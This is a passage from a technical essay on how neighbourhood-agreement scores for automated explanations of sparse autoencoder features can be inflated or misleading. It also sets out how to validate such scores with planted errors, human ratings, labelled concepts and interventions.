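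A later version of this metric gives the same score when the whole map is stretched in one direction, because all the triangles keep their relative areas. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) note this in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* and advise against using the metric as the only criterion.

Network drawings, which show items as dots and links as lines, have the same problem. van Wageningen and Mchedlidze (2025) took drawings of five networks and moved the dots in small random steps towards a target shape, such as a cross, a grid or a dinosaur. They mostly accepted a step only if the chosen quality metrics stayed within 0.0025 of their original values, or within 5% for the number of crossing lines. With one metric held nearly fixed, many drawings reached the target shape, though this was hardest when the metric was stress. With all four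 held nearly fixed, the method almost never succeeded, except on a tree-like network whose branches can move freely. Combining metrics therefore helps, but how much it helps depends on how far the data allow a drawing to change without changing its scores much.

Neuroscience offers a closer parallel to a set of explanations than either kind of picture does. Researchers there score how similar a model's activity is to brain recordings. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusted synthetic data to raise its similarity scores with five sets of recordings. Some of the data scored close to 1, particularly on CKA, without encoding the task information in the recordings. The score at which most of this information appeared also differed greatly between measures, so no single threshold for "similar enough" would work for all of them.

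These results show that a useless result can get a high score, but not that this is common. The low odds Machado and colleagues give also assume that nobody is optimising the score. That assumption would be false if developers rewarded an explainer model for neighbourhood agreement during training, or kept whichever prompt scored highest.

### Several scores can amount to one

Reporting many metrics doesn't protect against a misleading score if they all measure the same thing. In *Metric Design != Metric Behavior*, Bae, Jeon and Seo (2025) made 300 maps of each of 96 datasets, using methods chosen at random from a set of 40, and ranked the maps by each metric. They then grouped the metrics that produced similar rankings. The five resulting groups didn't match the usual division into local, cluster-level and global metrics. The largest group contained mostly local metrics, but also some cluster-level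 and global ones.

An evaluation that draws several metrics from one group favours methods that do well on that group. To test a remedy, Bae and colleagues repeatedly picked sets of metrics and checked how much the ranking of maps changed between sets. Picking one metric from each group gave more stable rankings than picking at random or balancing the three design types when there were at least five groups, but with four there was no significant difference. Stable rankings can still be inaccurate, because a well-spread set of metrics could miss the same fault every time.

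*From Plato to Aristotle* examined the spanning-tree overlap that You and colleagues used as a global measure. On pairs of image and language models, about 88% of the links that two trees shared were between nearest neighbours, so the score mostly repeated neighbour overlap at k = 1.

For a single dictionary and a fixed k, overlap, R(k), Jaccard and NDCG usually move together, so if an explainer beats a rival on all four, that should count as one result. Reporting overlap, trustworthiness and a test of explanations against text would be more informative, because their results can differ.

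Nobody appears to have published an attempt to inflate a neighbourhood score for features. The four ways to inflate a score described below are inferred from the formulas, and their examples are invented.

### Explanations that are all wrong in the same way

Take six features, for loops, comments and strings in Python and the same three in JavaScript. A source file usually contains one language, so each feature's two functional neighbours are the other two in its language. Suppose the embedding model also places explanations of the same language closest together. With k = 2, different errors have very different effects:

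| Explanations | Number wrong | Overlap, Q(2) |
|---|---|---|
| all correct | 0 | 1.00 |
| languages exchanged for the two loop features only | 2 | 0.33 |
| languages exchanged for the comment and string features | 4 | 0.33 |
| languages exchanged for all six features | 6 | 1.00 |
| loops, comments and strings rotated within each language | 6 | 1.00 |

When every explanation names the wrong language, the Python loop feature has the explanation "JavaScript loops". Its nearest explanations are "JavaScript comments" and "JavaScript strings", which belong to the Python comment and string features, so both neighbours match. Correcting the two loop explanations makes them better but lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.33, below the chance level of 0.40.

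This holds more generally. Suppose feature i receives the explanation that belongs to feature σ(i), where σ is some reordering of the features. The semantic rank of j for i changes from rᵢⱼ to the rank of σ(j) for σ(i). If

$$r_{\sigma(i)\,\sigma(j)}=r_{ij}\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

then every entry of the co-ranking matrix stays the same, and so do overlap, R(k), trustworthiness, continuity and the rank errors. The result is also the same if the reordering preserves the functional ranks instead. If it preserves distances as well as ranks, then stress, Shepard goodness and CKA don't change either. A larger set of guardrail metrics is no help here, because they all depend only on relations between items. A permutation test doesn't help either, since random shuffles destroy the pattern that the consistent error keeps.

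Real dictionaries are rarely this symmetrical. JavaScript features probably have HTML features nearby, and Python features may have data analysis features nearby, so a full exchange would lose the matches with neighbours outside each group. But if the groups have hundreds of features and k is 10, few neighbours are outside the group, though a larger k would include more. Detecting rotations inside a group requires a k much smaller than the group.

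Another possible check is to hide the pairing between the two spaces and let software recover it from distances alone. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) does this for objects in neural networks and in human similarity judgements, using Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. For features, with D for functional distances and D′ for distances between explanations, the method would look for the matching Γ that minimises

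$$\sum_{i,j,a,b}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{ab}\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ia}\,\Gamma_{jb}$$

where Γᵢₐ is the weight with which feature i goes to explanation a. If the best matching sent the Python features to explanations that other features hold, those explanations would deserve a closer look.

Matching of this kind can show differences that a correlation misses. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) compared human judgements of colour similarity with GPT-4's and with LAB, a standard colour space. The correlations were close, at 0.77 and 0.71, but the matching showed that GPT-4 captured the human structure far better than LAB did.

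Applied to features, the method compares two kinds of distance that have no common unit, and most functional distances are noisy. It also fails where it would be most useful. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) shows that structure alone determines a unique matching only if something breaks the symmetry. If two groups are interchangeable, the correct pairing and the swapped one fit equally well.

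Comparing explanations with text is the reliable way to catch consistent errors. If an explainer swapped two programming languages throughout, checking one explanation per group would reveal it, but finding errors within a group requires checking individual features. The check must also be independent of whatever caused the error. Suppose a bug in the pipeline always marks the token after the active one, so that a feature for "San" gets the explanation "the word Francisco". Features for the same word would still receive similar explanations, so the neighbour score would hardly fall. The explanations might also pass fuzzing if it used the same faulty marks, but a fresh run of the model would reveal the mistake. A bug like this seems a more likely source of consistent error than a complete swap of two languages.

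### Copying the neighbours' wording

An explainer might receive the explanations of a feature's co-active neighbours as context. If it reuses words from those explanations, the semantic lists become more similar to the functional lists, whether or not the new explanations are better.

Only a little borrowing is needed. Suppose two features are often active together, and their accurate explanations, "verbs of drinking" and "coffee", have embeddings **u** and **v** of length 1 with a cosine of 0. If each explanation adds the other's content with weight c, the embeddings become **u** + c**v** and **v** + c**u**, and their cosine is

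$$\frac{2c}{1+c^2}$$

With c = 0.2 the cosine is 0.38, and with c = 0.5 it is 0.80. The explanations "Verbs of drinking, often near coffee" and "coffee, often near verbs of drinking" would probably be in each other's neighbour lists. The "often near" phrases are true, but they add little information about when each feature is active. A scorer that took them literally might predict that the first feature is active in any passage about coffee.

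Copying raises overlap, R(k) and NDCG. It should also raise continuity by bringing missing neighbours closer. A plain shuffle would not reveal the copying, because the shuffled explanations no longer belong to the features they were copied between. Neither would computing the functional lists on fresh text, because a feature's strongest neighbours should be much the same in any large sample.

A more revealing control would give a second explainer only the neighbours' explanations and none of the text on which the feature is active. If its explanations score nearly as high as the real ones, the score is not evidence that the original explainer used the text. Another warning sign is a large gain against co-activation with little gain against decoder direction and none in fuzzing. Co-activation and decoder direction are related, so better explanations should produce some gain against both.

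The simplest defence is to withhold neighbours from the explainer, but then it can't use them for contrast. An explainer that knows about the other San Francisco features can state how this one differs. Such explanations would be more precise, but they might share fewer words with their neighbours' explanations and so receive a lower neighbourhood score. If an explainer uses neighbours in this way, any improvement should be measured with tests against text.

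### Vague and repeated explanations

Identical explanations can distort neighbour lists by accident, but they can also raise the score. For example, an "explainer" could sort a dictionary of 16,384 features into groups of 11 that are often active together, without reading any text, and give each feature its group's name ("group 1", "group 2" and so on) as its explanation. With k = 10, each feature's semantic list is the other ten members of its group. If six of those are functional neighbours on average, the overlap is 0.60, nearly a thousand times the chance level, even though the explanations contain no information about any feature.

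Vague but truthful explanations can raise the score in the same way. If all 11 features in a group respond to recipes, labelling each one "cooking" would also give a score of 0.60. More specific explanations such as "oven temperatures" and "olive oil" might score lower, because the embedding model could place the first near explanations about weather.

Shared explanations are easier to detect at a smaller k. At k = 1, ten identical explanations tie for nearest neighbour. If the nearest functional neighbour belongs to the group 80% of the time and the tie is broken at random, the expected overlap is only 0.08. A sharp drop in R(k) below some group size therefore suggests that the explanations identify groups rather than individual features. Trustworthiness wouldn't show this, since all the neighbours come from the right region.

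The way software breaks ties can also inflate a score. Suppose 10% of the features are dead, they all have the explanation "never active", and simple matching defines the functional space. The dead features agree with one another in every chunk of text, so they tie in both spaces. If the software breaks these ties by index, each dead feature gets the same ten neighbours in both spaces, which gives it an overlap of 1. If the live features average 0.20, the dictionary's average rises to 0.28. Breaking ties randomly and independently in each space would give the dead features an overlap of about 0.006.

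Removing dead features, averaging over ties and counting features with identical explanations as one item all protect against this. Researchers should also report how many distinct explanations the dictionary has. The "group 1" explainer is a useful baseline, because if a real explainer doesn't beat it at small k, there is no evidence from the score that the real explainer can tell similar features apart.

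### Choosing the settings after seeing the results

A neighbourhood score depends on the embedding model, k, the layer, the definition of behaviour and the rules for leaving features out. Someone who tries many combinations and reports the best can raise any of the scores without changing an explanation, even if they don't intend to mislead. Mercorio and colleagues found that the choice of embedding model alone changed how well SFAL agreed with human ratings.

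The choice of which features to exclude is probably the easiest setting to adjust, because each exclusion has a plausible excuse. Suppose the average overlap is 0.20, and the least active 30% of features average 0.05. Excluding them raises the average to (0.20 − 0.3 × 0.05)/0.7 = 0.26, even if every remaining feature keeps its score. Anyone who excludes features should report the result with and without them.

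Such choices can also reverse a conclusion. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the conflicting findings of four studies of the same kinds of model to differences in k, sample size, layers, calibration and measure. One of its results complicates the safeguard of repeating the whole layer search inside each shuffle, which You and colleagues adopted from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

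The best score from shuffled data depends on the models as well as on the number of layers, so subtracting it can remove a real trend. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the best CKA score over layers changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Fixing the layer before computing any scores avoids the problem. When *From Plato to Aristotle* fixed it at the middle or the end of the model, the trend kept its sign after calibration. These results weaken the earlier finding that global similarity mostly stops growing once researchers correct for chance. The calibrated best score is still a valid test of whether two models share anything, but it is a poor way to rank them.

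Shuffling explanations among features does not test which explainer is better, so comparisons between explainers need a different safeguard. If an analyst compares two equally good explainers under 60 independent settings, the first explainer's largest lead over the second will average about 2.3 standard errors, which would look significant on its own. Real settings overlap, so the largest lead would typically be smaller, but it would still be biased in the same direction.

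A suitable test would use the difference between the two explainers' scores for each feature. The analyst groups similar features into blocks, reverses the sign of the differences in a random half of the blocks, and finds the largest average lead across all 60 settings, using the same reversals for each setting. Repeating this several hundred times, with a new random half each time, shows how large a lead the search produces when neither explainer is better. The analyst could instead choose the settings on one dictionary and report the comparison on another, with no changes in between, which is easier to explain.

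## Testing a score against independent evidence

The cheapest way for a researcher to find out whether a neighbourhood score tracks correct explanations is to plant errors on purpose.

### Planted errors

The researcher picks a share p of the features at random and shuffles the explanations among them. The dictionary still has the same explanations, so the semantic space keeps its shape. A shared neighbour survives only if both features in the pair kept their own explanations, which has a probability of (1 − p)². The expected score is therefore

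$$R_p(k)\approx(1-p)^2\,R_0(k)$$

Replacing 10% of the explanations should lower R(k) by 19%, and replacing half should lower it by 75%. A much smaller drop suggests that many explanations are interchangeable, like the 101 "plural nouns" labels.

The score should also be lower for altered features than for intact ones. The researcher can measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a random intact feature scores higher than a random altered one, with ties counting half. Altered features drop to about zero, but some intact features may already score that low. Suppose half of the features originally share several neighbours and the other half share none. After the researcher alters 10%, about 55% of the dictionary scores zero, and only 18% of those features have a planted error. The AUROC is 0.75, and a low score alone is weak evidence that an explanation is wrong.

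Random replacements are easy to detect because they are badly wrong, as when a bridge feature is labelled "tax law". Explainers more often make near misses, so the second round should use explanations that are too broad ("structures" for "bridges"), too narrow ("suspension bridges") or about a related concept ("tunnels"). It is best to change one feature's explanation at a time, leaving its neighbours' explanations intact, and to count how often that feature's score falls. If random replacements lower a feature's overlap by 0.20 on average and near misses lower it by 0.01, the score is 20 times less sensitive to near misses, the errors that matter most. Explanations that are too broad may even raise the score, as the "cooking" example suggested.

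Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for a neighbourhood score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) is the closest precedent. It tested 18 metrics that compare a neuron's activity with labels for a concept. One test deleted half of the correct labels at random, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The other added as many false labels as there were true ones, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ideal ones.

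Only five metrics clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (Jaccard overlap) and the area under the precision–recall curve. Balanced accuracy, the usual way to report fuzzing, detected the added labels on only 54% of real neurons, because it barely falls when activations are rare. If a neuron is active on one input in 1,000, doubling the labels adds false positives on about 0.1% of the other inputs, so balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995. F1, which combines precision and recall, falls from 1 to 0.67.

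Replacing the random extra labels with labels from a real broader category gave nearly the same results. This may not hold for neighbourhood scores, which depend on where the embedding model places the new wording.

### How many human ratings it takes

The next step is to ask people to judge features. The researcher should choose these at random, without looking at their scores, from the features that are active often enough to judge. Reporting results separately for each layer and using at least two explanations per feature would avoid two weaknesses of SFAL's user study.

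Raters need to see text that doesn't activate the feature as well as text that does. Oikarinen and colleagues show that checking an explanation only against strongly activating inputs measures how many of those inputs it fits, so the explanation "animals" gets a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to pets. Mercorio and colleagues used the most strongly activating text in their user study, so their ratings of broad explanations may be too high.

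Raters should also read the text before the explanation. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) watched three experts judge features with a visual tool. One expert read the phrases shared by several explanations before reading the text, and later reversed three judgements. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, which they didn't see in the two experts who read the text first.

A common aim is to show that a neighbourhood score agrees with the ratings better than fuzzing does. Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin (1992), in *Comparing Correlated Correlation Coefficients*, give a simple test for two correlations that share the same ratings. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two scores' correlations with the ratings, rₓ their correlation with each other, and z₁ and z₂ the Fisher transforms of r₁ and r₂, where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For N features,

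$$Z=(z_1-z_2)\sqrt{\frac{N-3}{2(1-r_x)h}}\qquad h=\frac{1-f\,\overline{r^2}}{1-\overline{r^2}}\qquad f=\frac{1-r_x}{2(1-\overline{r^2})}$$

where the bar marks the average of r₁² and r₂², and f is capped at 1. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs Z to exceed 1.96 in size. To have an 80% chance of this, the expected Z must be about 2.80, and solving for N gives

$$N=3+2(1-r_x)\,h\left(\frac{2.80}{z_1-z_2}\right)^2$$

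For true correlations of 0.60 and 0.50 and rₓ = 0.3, the z values are 0.693 and 0.549, h is 1.22, and N is about 650. With 100 features, the chance of detecting this difference would be only about 19%.

| True correlations with the ratings | Features needed if rₓ = 0.3 | Features needed if rₓ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | about 180 | about 90 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | about 650 | about 310 |
| 0.60 and 0.55 | about 2,430 | about 1,170 |

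The correlation between the two scores makes a large difference, so a small pilot study should estimate it first. Rating 650 features is a lot of work but feasible. Kim and colleagues' experts took 45 to 56 seconds per feature to decide whether its explanations were adequate. At that pace, each rater would need 8 to 10 hours for all 650.

The formula assumes normally distributed data. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, simulated ten tests for this comparison and found five acceptable, ranking Williams' test first and the one given above fourth. None was reliable for every kind of non-normal data. Strongly skewed data raised the false-positive rate far above 5%, and for some distributions larger samples made this worse. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) raises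 the same concern about Williams' test.

Overlap scores at small k include many zeros, and fuzzing scores are skewed, so the formula is best used only for planning. For the final comparison, the researcher can draw features with replacement several thousand times and recompute the difference between the correlations each time. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, the correlations differ. Researchers who also want to report the standard tests can run them with *cocor*, a free software package.

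### Features with known concepts

People who rate explanations by reading text or looking at images can miss what a feature responds to. Labelled data offer a more reliable standard. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds labelled with details such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 features, on the outputs of the image models CLIP and DINOv2.

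For each labelled concept, they found the feature whose activating images best matched the labelled ones, as measured by F1. They then included up to two more features, as long as each improved the match, because one concept is often split across features. They also subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because larger dictionaries are more likely to contain a good match by chance.

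A match can still come from a coincidence, such as a bird's usual background. They therefore had an image generator change one detail at a time, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one. The features matched to "spotted" should switch on, and those matched to "plain" should switch off. Their second score is

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each Δ is the average change in whether any matched feature is active, for the added and the removed concept. A perfect result is 1 − (−1) = 2. In the everyday scenes the generator only removed objects, so the best possible score there is 1.

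The two scores did not always improve together. For one type of SAE trained on the birds, matching improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs, those with better matching also tended to have a better response to edits on the birds, but not on the everyday scenes. Moderate dictionary sizes gave the best balance between the two scores.

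Both scores dropped clearly for an untrained SAE. But CKNNA, the neighbourhood score that Zaigrajew and colleagues used on images, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones, probably because a random projection roughly preserves which images are close together. Automated scoring of explanations can also fail to separate the two. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for SAEs with partly random features and 0.90 for fully trained ones. A neighbourhood score should be tested with the same control, though a high score for random features wouldn't prove it wrong, since a random feature can still have an accurate explanation.

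Klotz and colleagues score SAEs rather than explanations, but their method can supply features whose right explanation is known. A researcher could select features that match one concept closely and respond correctly to edits, so that the concept's name is the right explanation. For each feature, the researcher would keep all other explanations fixed, try the right name and then several wrong ones, including close relatives such as "striped breast", and check how often the right name gets the highest neighbourhood score.

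Oikarinen and colleagues similarly compared metrics on neurons with known concepts, such as neurons for a model's output classes. On a scale where guessing scores about 0 and perfect ranking scores 1, correlation scored 0.88. It scored only 0.66 when half of the inputs came from the most strongly activating ones, as in common versions of simulation scoring. The main limit of such tests is that they only cover features for things someone has labelled, since other features have no known answer to check against.

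### Interventions

A more direct test runs the model on new text and changes its features. For *From Input to Output*, Liu and colleagues built an agent that writes three descriptions of each feature and scores them separately:

- **Input score.** A language model writes prompts that fit the description of the feature's triggers and others that fall just outside it. The score combines the share of the first group that activates the feature with the share of the second that doesn't.
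- **Output score.** The agent amplifies the feature and records which next tokens become more or less likely. The description of the feature's effects gains credit for covering promoted tokens and loses credit for covering suppressed ones.
- **Functional score.** A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports a stated link between the triggers and the effects.

On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, the agent averaged 91% on the Input score and 67% on the Output score, so effects seem harder to describe than triggers. Two researchers rated 40 features without seeing the scores, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the Functional score. They didn't check the other two scores.

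A feature's triggers can be easy to describe even when its effects are hard to describe, because different parts of the SAE control them. The encoder determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the model's activations. Training requires only that the two together help rebuild those activations. The model then uses the activations to predict the next token, which often has a different meaning from the current one. One feature is active on "tourism" and promotes destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. "Tourism" describes its triggers well but wouldn't help predict that amplifying the feature produces the names of Hawaiian islands.

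When the two meanings differ, they are usually still related, as they are here. Of the 215 features with reliable descriptions of both what they are active on and what they promote, only about 7% had no established link between the two. One of these is active on "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst".

Neighbourhood scores therefore need two separate tests. Scores that compare trigger descriptions with co-activation should correlate with the Input score, and scores that compare effect descriptions with output effects should correlate with the Output score. If the trigger-based score correlated equally well with both, it would probably be measuring how clear a feature is in general.

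Tests on new text can also disagree with the usual explanation scores. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features that scored above 0.9 on automated interpretability but never responded to new passages written to activate them. Three of these failures may be due to how the passages began. Some features with low automated scores responded reliably and looked interpretable.

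### Checking for a shared cause

A neighbourhood score may agree with outside evidence because both depend on some simpler property of the features. A study of a different question shows how to check for this.

Retraining an SAE from a different random start recovers some features but not others, and a good explanation score is weak evidence that a feature will come back. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, while automated interpretability scores didn't rise steadily with the amount of data.

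In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict, from a single training run, which features would reappear in other runs. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M with different random starts and called a feature stable if both other SAEs had a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowding alone had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency and 0.869 for six statistics together.

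Crowding and stability are both computed from decoder cosines, so the result could have been an artefact of how densely the directions are packed. To test this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other SAE's directions, which preserves their arrangement relative to one another but destroys any correspondence with the first SAE. No feature then reached a cosine of 0.7, so they labelled the best-matching features as stable, keeping the share of stable features the same as before. Crowding then predicted stability with an AUROC of about 0.501, no better than guessing.

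A crowded feature might also have matched a nearby direction instead of its true counterpart. They checked this using the tokens on which the features are active, which had not been used in the matching. Matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had at most 0.03. As they acknowledge, this doesn't show that matched features play the same causal role.

For a semantic-functional score, the equivalent of rotating the embeddings is to shuffle explanations, as in a permutation null, but only among features with similar crowding in both spaces. Rotating the explanation embeddings would not work because it leaves the neighbour lists unchanged. The researcher would average each feature's score over many shuffles and correlate these averages with the human ratings. If the averages predict the ratings nearly as well as the real scores do, the agreement comes from crowding.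 The real scores should also predict the ratings among features with similar crowding.

A similar test to the token check is to write new text from each explanation and run the model on it. The feature should respond to that text more strongly than its nearest semantic neighbour does. The neighbour takes the place of the second-best match in the token check. This test would also catch consistent errors, such as the swap of Python and JavaScript.

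### What a low score can mean

A single feature may score low because its explanation is poor or because the feature has no pattern to explain. Paulo and Belrose tried to remove the same ambiguity.

Kim and colleagues' study suggests that such features are common. Three experts each labelled a small sample of the 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and a classifier labelled the rest. For each expert, 43–46% of the features fell in the category for activity without a coherent pattern. These shares are rough because the classifier's labels were often wrong.

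Scores alone were poor at finding features without a pattern. On a reference set of 233 features, a score-threshold rule recognised only 10% of those without a pattern and passed 58% of them as well explained. The experts recognised 67–87%. The rates for a whole dictionary could be quite different, because the reference set contains many ambiguous features and one of the paper's authors made the final decisions on it with help from a language model.

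The following checks distinguish between the possible causes if the researcher runs them in order, because each check is valid only if the earlier ones found no fault.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern in the feature | Show people active and inactive text without the explanation | They can't tell which is which |
| Wrong explanation | Write new text that fits the explanation and text just outside it | The feature doesn't respond as described |
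| Poor embedding model | Ask people which explanations are closest in meaning, and try a second embedding model | The semantic neighbours change and the score rises |
| Poor functional measure | Rebuild the functional list from another sample of text, with shorter chunks and with decoder directions | The functional neighbours change a lot |
| Related features with unlike meanings | Read the missing neighbours and the text they share with the feature | They occur together for a clear reason but mean different things |

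The last two causes are the easiest to confuse. Suppose a feature for oven temperatures has functional neighbours for flour, butter and baking tins. If these neighbours change completely with a new sample of recipes, the measure is too noisy for judging the explanation. If the same neighbours return but disappear when the chunks shrink from 256 tokens to 10, the measure reflects the topic of the passage. If they remain in the 10-token chunks, because recipes often mention the tin and the temperature in one sentence, the features are related, and the explanation "oven temperatures" should stay as it is despite its low score.
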